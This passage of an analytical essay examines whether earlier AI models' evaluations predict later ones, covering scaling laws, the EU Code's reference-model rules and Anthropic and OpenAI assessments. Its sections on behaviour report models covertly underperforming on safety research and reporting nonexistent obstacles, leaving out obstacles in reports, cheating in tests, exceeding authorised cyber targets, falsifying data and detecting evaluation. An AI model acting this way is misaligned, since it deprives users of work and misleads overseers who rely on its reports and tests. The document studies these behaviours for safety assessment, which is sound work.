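The new model's ten failures are strong evidence against this forecast, because ten straight failures have a probability of only 0.8% if the success rate is 38%. The forecast may be too high because it treats the whole rise as an effect of compute, although A3 also uses extended reasoning and A1 and A2 don't. If compute accounts only for the rise from A1 to A2, adding one more such rise to A3's log-odds gives 31%. Ten failures are still unlikely at that rate, and the rise from A1 to A2 is only the difference between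 two successes and four. Using a trend also doesn't avoid the reference class problem, because the forecaster must still decide which earlier models to include.

### Predicting from a few shared abilities

Fitting a scaling law originally meant training a series of models for the purpose. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which use the published scores of existing models instead. They assumed that scores on many benchmarks mostly reflect a few underlying abilities, and that families of models differ in how much ability they gain from the same compute. For each ability *s* and family *f*,

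*s* = θ_*f* log *C* + ν_*f*

and the score on another task is

score = *h* / (1 + e^(−(α + β₁*s*₁ + … + β_*k* *s*_*k*)))

where *h* is the highest possible score. Each family has its own θ and ν, while all families share α, the βs and *h*. The abilities come from principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few combinations that keep most of the variation.

Developer A's models could therefore gain less ability from compute than developer B's, while both developers' models followed the same curve from ability to success at the cyber task. An evaluator could also estimate a new model's abilities from cheap benchmarks, then use the second formula to predict its success without knowing its compute.

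In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the main "ability" found by observational scaling laws is largely a stand-in for model size, because size predicts scores so strongly. The method also ignores measurement error, such as wrongly labelled answers, so it can fit quirks of particular benchmarks. Kearns's alternative lets size influence abilities and abilities influence scores, and it allows for error in the scores. It predicted scores on benchmark tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than an observational scaling law did. This tested predictions for new tasks, so it doesn't show how well either method predicts later models.

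### Trends checked against later models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested predictions across time. They sorted open-weight models into four periods ending in March 2025, with the last three covering three months each. They then fitted the S-shaped curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

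Developers can fine-tune the same base model in many ways, so models with equal training compute often get different scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated, for each amount of compute, the score that 98% of models don't exceed. For 10²⁴ FLOPs, this was 54% on hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. If these estimates still hold in the next period, 98% of the new models should score at or below the estimate for their compute. The coverage error is the difference between the actual share and 98%.

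The error stayed within two percentage points on four of the six benchmarks, which test general knowledge, graduate-level science and several kinds of reasoning. In mathematics, more of the later models exceeded the curve than expected, and the curve kept moving up. The same happened to a lesser extent in instruction-following.

A two-point error is weak evidence that the curve was accurate. The curve was meant to be above 98% of models, so even one that is far too high, with every model below it, has an error of only two points. If the curve is too low, a two-point error means that 4% of models exceeded it, twice as many as intended. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Using compute improved the forecasts, but over such short periods even a flat line wasn't far off.

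The test also covered only amounts of compute that had appeared in the earlier period, but a frontier model may use more than any predecessor. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training could raise the curve, and that too many later models would then lie above the original one. Their method can therefore detect such a change only after the models exist.

AISI tracks a trend closer to dangerous capability, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

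### Predicting how much a model helps people

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want to forecast harmful uplift, meaning how much more harm people could do with a model than with ordinary tools. They measure it as a ratio:

*U* = performance with AI / performance without AI

Trials with people can take months, while new models appear much more often. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose estimating *U* for a new minor version from its scores *B*₁, …, *B*_*n* on benchmarks:

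*U* ≈ β₁*B*₁ + … + β_*n* *B*_*n*

The coefficients would come from trials of older models. Researchers would run new trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold.

The paper does not fit this formula to data or report any test of it. Fitting it would be hard with the data in the paper's review of earlier trials, which lists only nine values of *U*, from five studies. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two studies of planning tasks gave 2.1 and 1.5, and a study of a virology task gave 1.32. A model has only one set of benchmark scores, so no choice of coefficients could reproduce all three values. The formula would also need terms for the task and the participants, and nine values are too few to estimate them.

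Another difficulty is that the ratio *U* is infinite if nobody succeeds without AI but some people succeed with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite value as a warning that the model has given people a new capability, but a regression can't use it. Hong and colleagues' trial also shows that good benchmark scores don't guarantee uplift.

### Sudden gains in capability

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A forecast based on earlier models' success rate would have been near zero. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that it averaged 22 steps per attempt and did much better than earlier leading models. GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the attack, in two of ten attempts.

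The way evaluators count successes explains part of such a jump, because they count an attack as a success only if every step succeeds. If each of 32 steps has an independent 90% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. At 96% per step, it succeeds 27% of the time. Evaluators who recorded only full successes could miss steady improvement in the individual steps until the overall success rate rose suddenly.

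That can't be the whole explanation, because scores also rose sharply on AISI's shorter tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of the expert-level tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71.4%.

OpenAI's next step up was larger. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of tests against real software and hardware with no planted flaws. On the easy challenges, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On another set of 22 cyber targets, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one success for Sol and ten for Astra.

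Sol's results were an excellent guide to Astra's on a biology test but a very poor one on the cyber targets. In the biology test, the models predicted whether altered virus shells would assemble correctly, and the correlation between their predictions and laboratory results was 0.529 for Sol and 0.528 for Astra. An evaluator may therefore need a different reference class for each capability, even when comparing the same two models.

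### Changes in behaviour between neighbouring models

After an incident involving earlier models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing very hard or impossible cyber tasks would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort and without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while Astra never did. OpenAI had selected the hardest tasks, so 55.4% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in normal use.

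Sol's rate also depends on the version of the test. It was 59.6% when OpenAI reran the test in a slightly updated version. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test. Astra's rate was zero each time.

The updated results also include GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model from the same generation as Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
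|---|---|---|---|
| Successes on 22 cyber targets | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Went beyond its authorised target | 59.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 11% | 0% |

GPT-6 Sol was similar to GPT-5.6 Sol in cyber ability but behaved much more like Astra. An evaluator could have predicted its ability from models of similar strength, but would have needed models with similar training to predict its behaviour.

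A different test suggested the opposite. AISI simulated hard cyber tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra completed unauthorised attacks on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The whole environment was simulated. Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected its behaviour.

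Instructions made a large difference. In OpenAI's published results, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

The improvement from Sol to Astra varied widely across other tests. In a simulated research task by the evaluation company Apollo Research, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When OpenAI simulated about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Apollo warned that its low rates are weak evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra often wrote that it was being evaluated (in about half of samples at maximum effort).

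### A tendency that nobody had been measuring

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did less work on safety research without telling the user. To test this, OpenAI gave models pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, says Astra completed 10% of the graded items under the safety description and 16% under the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

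The gap between the two descriptions grew from almost nothing to six points during Astra's reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards successful behaviour. An early checkpoint of Astra would therefore have been as misleading as Sol. When OpenAI excluded every sample in which Astra's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 points. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation but hasn't established the cause.

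A forecaster who considered the question and used Sol's record would have predicted no gap. But OpenAI built the test only after researchers noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its monitors didn't flag this behaviour as misalignment.

### Do capabilities carry over better than tendencies?

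There are reasons to expect capabilities to carry over better than tendencies. Capabilities depend largely on compute, data and training methods, which developers rarely give up. Developers often try to change tendencies from one model to the next, and Astra's results show that a single stage of training or a change to the instructions can have a large effect on them.

Yet some tendencies are stable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rule-breaking rates in AISI's cyber tests of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and if the other two had about as many, chance could easily explain these differences.

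Odds put changes in common and rare outcomes on the same scale.

| Measure | Earlier model | Later model | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level cyber tasks solved | GPT-5.4: 52.4% | GPT-5.5: 71.4% | 2.3 times higher |
| Easy FrontierCyber challenges solved | GPT-5.6 Sol: 14% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% | 10 times higher |
| Cheating in AISI's cyber tests | GPT-5.4: 14.1% | GPT-5.5: 11.4% | 1.3 times lower |
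| Unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% | 6 times higher |
| Serious flags in simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.135% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.063% | 2.1 times lower |
| Falsified data in Apollo's simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.17% | 330 times lower |

The largest and smallest changes are both in tendencies. GPT-5.5 cheated about as often as GPT-5.4, even though it was much better at the expert-level tasks. Capabilities and tendencies differ more clearly in the direction of change, since both capabilities in the table rose while the tendencies moved both ways. A new flagship model is usually at least as capable as the last, but it isn't safe to make a similar assumption about its behaviour.

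Evaluators also can't measure capabilities entirely separately from tendencies, because a model can score low by refusing to answer. On a set of 60 biology troubleshooting questions, OpenAI reports that Astra scores 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes, and OpenAI's threshold of concern, 80%, lies between the two. Covert underperformance is harder to correct for, because the model doesn't openly refuse. In the invented example, evaluators would learn little about the new model's ability from the ten failures if they were refusals.

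This evidence isn't enough to show that earlier models predict later models' capabilities better than their tendencies. Zhang and colleagues studied thousands of models, but only on ordinary benchmarks and over short periods, while the evidence on tendencies comes from a few pairs of models. A fair comparison, which none of these works makes, would choose capability and tendency tests in advance, run both on many successive models, and record how far each new result was from the forecast.

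### Which comparisons become public

People are more likely to publish a surprising change than an uneventful result. If 5% of comparisons between neighbouring models revealed a break, and people published all of these but only 5% of the rest, about half of the published comparisons would show a break. System cards reduce this bias because developers also use them to report scores that barely changed, such as Astra's on the virus-shell test.

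The choice of tests introduces another bias. OpenAI designed its test for whether a model goes beyond the authorised target around a known failure of earlier models. Such a test tends to make the next model look better, even if that model has new faults that nobody is testing for. OpenAI first noticed Astra's covert underperformance on August 20, two weeks before its release, and didn't report the matched test until November.

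Developers also stop using tests that have become too easy. OpenAI dropped two older cyber tests when it assessed Astra because models were scoring too close to the maximum. This makes sense for assessing the newest model, but it leaves few tests that have been run on many generations of models under the same conditions.

Release decisions can hide changes in behaviour between models. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, in Digital Trends, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, so OpenAI didn't release it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. A forecaster who compared only the released models would see mostly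 stable behaviour and miss the decline in GPT-6.1 Astra.

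## When may an earlier model's assessment stand for a new one?

Developers release models too often to repeat every test on each one. They sometimes skip the most expensive tests and rely on the assessment of an earlier model, which becomes the reference model for the new one. The European Union has set conditions for this, and developers have their own rules.

### The conditions in the EU's Code of Practice

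The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. Before releasing such a model in the EU, a developer must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

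Appendix 2 reduces this work for a new model that closely resembles a "safe reference model". An earlier model can be a safe reference model for a particular risk on three conditions:

- It went on the market before the chapter came out, or the developer has completed the full assessment, judged the risks acceptable and reported to the AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted when the developer built the model itself.
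- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

"Safe" here means the risk is acceptable, which may be because of safeguards rather than a lack of ability. In the invented example, A3 could qualify despite its 18% success rate. A model released before July 2025 could qualify without having gone through the full assessment.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

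- The developer has looked for risks and foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. Developers may disregard a negligible margin of error, and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it is materially higher.

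A developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a new model could qualify for biology but not for cyberattacks. When a model qualifies, several duties no longer apply.

| Usual duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release | Not required for that risk |
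| Update the report on a leading model at least every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report where this is needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer must still send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

If the reference model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or complete all the work it skipped. That is a long time for a dangerous model to stay on the market, but other duties may apply sooner. For example, a serious incident involving a similar model can require the developer to update the new model's report.

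As of December 2026, the wording of Appendix 2 appears unchanged since July 2025, but the Commission now has more power to enforce it. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

A developer might also try to justify releasing a riskier model by pointing out that competitors already sell similarly unsafe ones. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told developers in July 2026 that it would accept this argument only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Appendix 2 is stricter because it requires the reference model's own risk to be acceptable. It also requires detailed knowledge of the reference model, which makes it hard to use a competitor's model.

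### Known differences and Hempel's rule

Suppose developer A wants to use A3 as the reference model for its new model, and the cyber task is one of the benchmarks. The new model failed all ten attempts, so its score of zero is lower than A3's 18%. But developers must leave a safety margin for measurement error, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Bringing that upper bound below 18% would take 16 straight failures. A3's own rate is also uncertain, and bringing the bound below 11%, the lower end of A3's range, would take 26.

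The requirement that a new model score no higher on any benchmark would exclude almost every model if developers applied it without tolerance. If two equally capable models took ten independent benchmarks and never tied, the chance that the newer one scored lower on all ten would be about one in a thousand. But any tolerance also admits some models that really are better, and the Code doesn't specify how large the tolerance or the safety margin should be.

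The Code's condition about known differences resembles Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity, though the Code doesn't mention him. Under both, a narrower description of the new case can prevent us from using an older result. They differ on which descriptions count. Hempel's 1965 version blocks the inference if any known feature has no known rate, while his 1968 version ignores such features. Under the Code's Appendix 2, a feature with an unmeasured effect counts if someone could reasonably expect it to raise the risk materially.

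| What developer A knows about the new model | Hempel, 1965 | Hempel, 1968 | Appendix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a new name and release date | Blocks the use of A3's result | Allows it | Allows it |
| It trained on records of real break-ins, with unmeasured effects | Blocks it | Allows it | Probably blocks it |
| It trained on such records, but A doesn't know this | Blocks it because of the name alone | Allows it | Allows it, unless there are other grounds for doubt |

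Appendix 2 handles the new name and the break-in records better than either version of Hempel's rule. But like Hempel's rule, it depends on what people know at the time, so a model can qualify more easily if its developer investigates less. If developer A never searched its training data for break-in records, it would have no known difference to report.

The Code partly addresses this. The developer must look for risks before making the comparison, and must use benchmarks that are at least state of the art. The clause about other reasonable grounds lets unexplained warning signs count, such as users reporting attacks that A3 could not have carried out. The safety margin must also allow for gaps in what the developer knows about the reference model. A developer can easily apply a margin to a score, for example by requiring the new model to score five points lower, but it is much less clear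 how to apply one to a list of known differences.

### How Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic's policy requires a new public risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than all models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, was weaker than Claude Mythos 5, so Anthropic used a shorter assessment for biological weapons. It ran automated tests but omitted red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials with people. It also didn't repeat an internal survey it had used to judge how far a model could automate AI research.

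Anthropic then reached its conclusions largely by comparing Sonnet 5 with three earlier models.

| Threshold | Reference model and its status | Conclusion about Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Sonnet 4.6, treated as above the threshold | Treated as above it, because it is broadly more capable |
| Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Opus 4.8, judged to be below | Below, because its capabilities are comparable |
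| Fully automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Mythos 5, judged to be below | Below, because it is less capable on every automated test |

Sonnet 5 was therefore judged dangerous based on the assessment of a weaker model, and safe based on the assessments of two others. Inferring safety in this way requires a much stronger assumption than inferring danger.

Suppose there are several routes by which a model could help someone make a weapon. Write *a*ᵢ(*m*) for how much help model *m* gives on route *i*, and *T* for the level at which that help becomes dangerous. A model is above the threshold if it reaches *T* on at least one route. To inherit danger, a new model needs to match the old one on only one dangerous route *j*:

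*a*ⱼ(new) ≥ *a*ⱼ(old) ≥ *T*

To inherit safety, it must be no better than the old one on any route:

*a*ᵢ(new) ≤ *a*ᵢ(old) < *T*, for every *i*

This includes routes that nobody has thought to test. If each of ten routes has an independent 5% chance of hiding an important improvement, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

Test scores that understate Sonnet 5's abilities also affect the two inferences differently. If evaluators give Sonnet 5 too little computing time, or it deliberately underperforms, it may seem no stronger than Opus 4.8 even if it is stronger. Neither problem would make it seem stronger than Sonnet 4.6 if it weren't.

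Sonnet 5's results show how hard it can be to rank models by overall ability. It did worse than Sonnet 4.6 on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce known software flaws, succeeding on 52.7% of tasks compared with 65.2%. But it did better on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw into a working attack, passing an average of 4.18 of 16 milestones compared with 3.07.

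The comparison with Opus 4.8 has the same problem. Anthropic used two automated tests for the threshold on new weapons. Sonnet 5 was worse than Opus 4.8 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but in most conditions it was better at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. Sonnet 5 would therefore not clearly meet the Code's condition about benchmark scores, although Anthropic was applying its own policy, not the Code.

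Anthropic's conclusion may still be right. The virus-shell test measures only one skill that a weapons developer would need. Outside reviewers later agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't replace the rare experts either. Because Sonnet 5 is weaker than Mythos 5, their agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion better than the close comparison with Opus 4.8 does. The conclusion about AI research relied from the start on a reference model well above Sonnet 5.

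### Inheriting a precaution

As a precaution, Anthropic treated Sonnet 4.6 as able to significantly help people make known weapons. It had not established that the model had this ability, but could not confidently rule it out. Anthropic extended this precaution to Sonnet 5. The earlier assessment is a good reason to apply the same safeguards, but it is weaker evidence about what Sonnet 5 can do. Anthropic also had evidence from automated tests of Sonnet 5, which it found consistent with significant help.

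OpenAI has followed a similar practice. In July 2025 it announced in its system card for ChatGPT agent that it would treat the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. It did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model a month later. If each successor inherits the label, the developer keeps its safeguards without having to prove danger again. But nobody may ever find out which model first reached the threshold, so a forecaster can learn little from the labels about how abilities have grown.

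### When ability and behaviour differ

A weaker model can be less safe than a stronger one, because risk depends on how a model behaves as well as on how capable it is. Suppose a strong model attempts something harmful in 1% of situations and succeeds in half of those attempts, while a weaker model attempts it in 5% of situations and succeeds in a fifth of them. The stronger model causes harm in 0.5% of situations and the weaker one in 1%.

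Sonnet 5 was less aligned than Anthropic's recent Opus and Mythos models, meaning its behaviour matched Anthropic's intentions less closely. Anthropic still judged that it didn't significantly increase the overall risk, mainly because it was much less capable. It almost always failed tests of whether it could carry out harmful tasks without a monitor noticing. This result answers the objection for harm that requires stealth, provided the tests brought out the model's full ability.

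Safeguards can make an even larger difference. Sonnet 5 scored 52.7% on CyberGym without safeguards and zero with Anthropic's default safeguards on. According to Anthropic's launch announcement in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is for approved organisations. A test of the model's ability with safeguards off is therefore evidence about both, but a test showing that Fable's safeguards block an attack is no evidence that Mythos would block it.

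For comparisons like these, the Code's glossary defines a "model" as a single version, so a developer couldn't use Fable's safeguards to justify releasing Mythos. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that biological evaluations have focused on ordinary public releases and covered programmes for trusted users less consistently.

### Setting the scope in advance

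Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The evaluation group METR reviewed their argument and noted in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic also applied its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models, within a specified scope.

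Setting a scope in advance has the same benefit as writing down a reference class before calculating its rate, if the scope is precise enough to exclude some models. METR (2026) describes the scope of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research as Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model. This scope has a clear upper limit, but it works only if people can agree on which models are less capable, and Sonnet 5's mixed results show that they may not.

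Evidence from earlier models can also support a claim about a stronger one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons for doubting that the newest models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and one of them is experience with earlier models. The others concern deliberately adversarial training experiments, the newest models' own training, and tests of their behaviour. One limitation Anthropic lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

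Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of this argument in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither.

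The reason why an earlier model's risk was low determines which later models its assessment can cover.

| Why the earlier model's risk was low | Later models this could cover | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| It lacked the necessary abilities | Models with no greater relevant ability | An improvement in any necessary ability |
| Safeguards prevented misuse | Models with equally effective safeguards | A new way around the safeguards |
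| It rarely tried to cause harm | Models with the same tendencies | A change in training, or good behaviour only during tests |

If METR is right, the August assessment rests mainly on the model's limited ability. It may cover a weaker model such as Sonnet 5, but it becomes less useful as successors grow more capable. An assessment based on good behaviour could in principle cover a stronger model, but the changes between OpenAI's recent models make that risky to assume.

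The assessment of a reference model can itself be doubtful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on much greater access to non-public information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Sonnet 5's assessment relied on the judgement that Mythos 5, one of those models, fell short of Anthropic's research threshold. Sonnet 5 was considerably weaker than Mythos 5, so it may still be below the threshold even if Mythos 5 was above it, but Anthropic would then need another argument to show this.

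### The case for reusing assessments

Full assessments are slow. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of a single risk, much longer than some outside evaluators get before a release. If developers had to repeat the full assessment for each minor version, evaluators might have to make every test shallower.

The case for reuse is strongest when a family of models is released together. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, imagines Anthropic training an Opus, a Sonnet and a Haiku model at the same time. If Anthropic could show that Opus, the most capable, was safe, and it gave the other two similar safeguards, it would need to do little extra work on them.

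Concentrating attempts at a dangerous task on the strongest model can give a tighter upper bound on every model's success rate. Suppose evaluators can make only 300 attempts. If they make 100 with each of three models and all fail, the upper bound for each model is about 3%. If they make all 300 with the strongest model and all fail, the bound is about 1%. That bound also applies to the other two models, as long as the evaluators have correctly identified the strongest one.

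Reuse can also free people to investigate new risks. Outside experts who don't have to repeat last year's biology tests on a smaller model could study how the newest one behaves when it works for days without supervision. But the Code doesn't require developers to use the saved effort this way, so a developer could spend less on safety instead.

### What critics object to

Much of the criticism concerns who makes the comparison. Martino Lena argues that developers still partly define what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. GovAI finds that the rules leave developers considerable discretion, and that differences in methods and baselines make their biological evaluations hard to compare. Developers must justify the comparison to the AI Office, which partly addresses this criticism. But the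 Office has to judge the justification without the independent tests that the comparison lets developers skip, and the public may not see even a summary.

Anthropic has itself warned that calling a model safer than its predecessor means "it scored better on a set of evals someone built" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). The benchmarks that Appendix 2 requires are also limited because they measure only abilities. A change in behaviour counts only if it is a known difference or gives other reasonable grounds for concern. Behaviour improved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, but their scores on OpenAI's cyber targets didn't show it, and a change for the worse could be just as hard to detect.

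Using a quick check to decide whether a model needs a thorough one is also circular. Independent evaluators might find a new way of causing harm that the developer missed, but Appendix 2 does not require them to test the model if the developer finds no such difference on its own.

Small increases can add up. Suppose a developer's reference model succeeds at a dangerous task in 8% of attempts, and each successor is one percentage point better than the model before it. If the developer treats each increase as minor and uses the latest model as the next reference, the third successor will reach 11%, above a 10% threshold, without a full assessment. Comparing every successor with the original model would reveal the total increase. The Code requires a reference model released since July 2025 to have completed the full assessment, but it's unclear whether a model can count if its developer used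 the exemptions for it.

Regulators could estimate how often quick comparisons miss a material increase in risk by fully assessing a random sample of the qualifying models. If 30 such assessments found no material increase, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be about 10%. That bound would apply only to models like those checked, and only to increases in risk that a full assessment can detect.

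## How should a decision be made when reference classes disagree?

Suppose a regulator forbids developer A from releasing the new model if its true success rate on the cyber task is above 10%. After the model's ten failures, partial pooling gives some estimates above that limit and some below it.

| Class of earlier models | Estimated rate | Chance of at least one success in the next five attempts | Chance that the true rate is above 10% |
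|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A's | 3.9% | 17% | 9% |
| All six | 5.7% | 23% | 18% |
| With extended reasoning | 21.5% | 69% | over 99% |

The last two columns use the beta curves from the pooling calculation. If a curve counts as *a* successes and *b* failures, including the new model's ten, the chance that the next five attempts all fail is

[*b*/(*a* + *b*)] × [(*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1)] × … × [(*b* + 4)/(*a* + *b* + 4)]

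For all six models, *a* is 0.96 and *b* is 15.9, so the chance of five failures is 77%. The table has no row for A's models with extended reasoning because there is only one, which isn't enough to estimate how much such models vary.

### Averaging over the classes

The regulator could take a weighted average of the classes' estimates. Equal weights give (3.9% + 5.7% + 21.5%)/3 = 10.4%, just over the 10% limit. If the other two classes share the remaining weight equally, the average is above 10% whenever the reasoning models get more than 31% of the weight.

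It also matters whether the regulator sets the weights before or after seeing the ten failures. The failures had a probability of 56% under the curve for A's models, 39% under the curve for all six and 7% under the curve for reasoning models. If the weights were equal beforehand, Bayes's theorem changes them to 55%, 38% and 7% respectively, and the weighted average falls to 5.8%. To end up above 10%, the regulator would have needed a starting weight of about 76% on the reasoning models. That weight isn't absurd, since extended reasoning seemed to explain most of the differences among the earlier models.

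*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points to climate science and epidemiology, where researchers weight competing models by how well they predict. Such weights are harder to check for AI risk than for weather, because evaluators have few new AI models to test them on, while forecasters can test theirs against the next day's weather. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which estimates how well security measures work, weights experts by how they rate their own expertise, but that may reward confidence more than accuracy.

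*Computing Reference Classes* suggests looking for logical grounds to choose among classes before weighting them. This is good advice here because the classes overlap, and A3 belongs to all three. If the regulator drops the class of all six models because the new model belongs to two narrower ones, the equal-weight average rises to 12.7%. Developer A could lower the average again by proposing more classes with low rates.

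Averaging can also mislead people about repeated attempts. Five independent attempts at a fixed rate of 10.4% would have a 42% chance of at least one success, but the average of the three figures in the table is 36%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the general reason. Suppose two people agree that two events are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their average probability that both events happen is 5/18, but multiplying their average probabilities for each event gives 1/4. The regulator should therefore answer the whole question within each class before averaging the answers.

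A single average also hides the disagreement. With equal weights, the estimate is above the limit, yet there is a 58% chance that the true rate is below it. *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) describes a related complaint that the amount of evidence behind a probability doesn't affect the choice in Bayesian decision-making.

### Keeping a set of probabilities

The regulator could instead keep all three probabilities without weighting the classes. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. Daniel Ellsberg's well-known urn example helps to explain its appeal. The urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities to the three colours makes both preferences maximise expected winnings, but a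 set of several assignments, combined with caution, can explain them.

A set of probabilities needs its own decision rule. Under Γ-maximin, the most cautious common rule, the decision-maker finds each option's worst expected result across the set and chooses the option whose worst result is best. Suppose releasing a model that is above the limit causes a loss of 4 units, and withholding one that is below it causes a loss of 1 unit. Releasing the model only to vetted organisations causes a loss of half a unit, whether it is above or below the limit.

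| Option | Expected cost, A's models | Expected cost, all six | Expected cost, reasoning models | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
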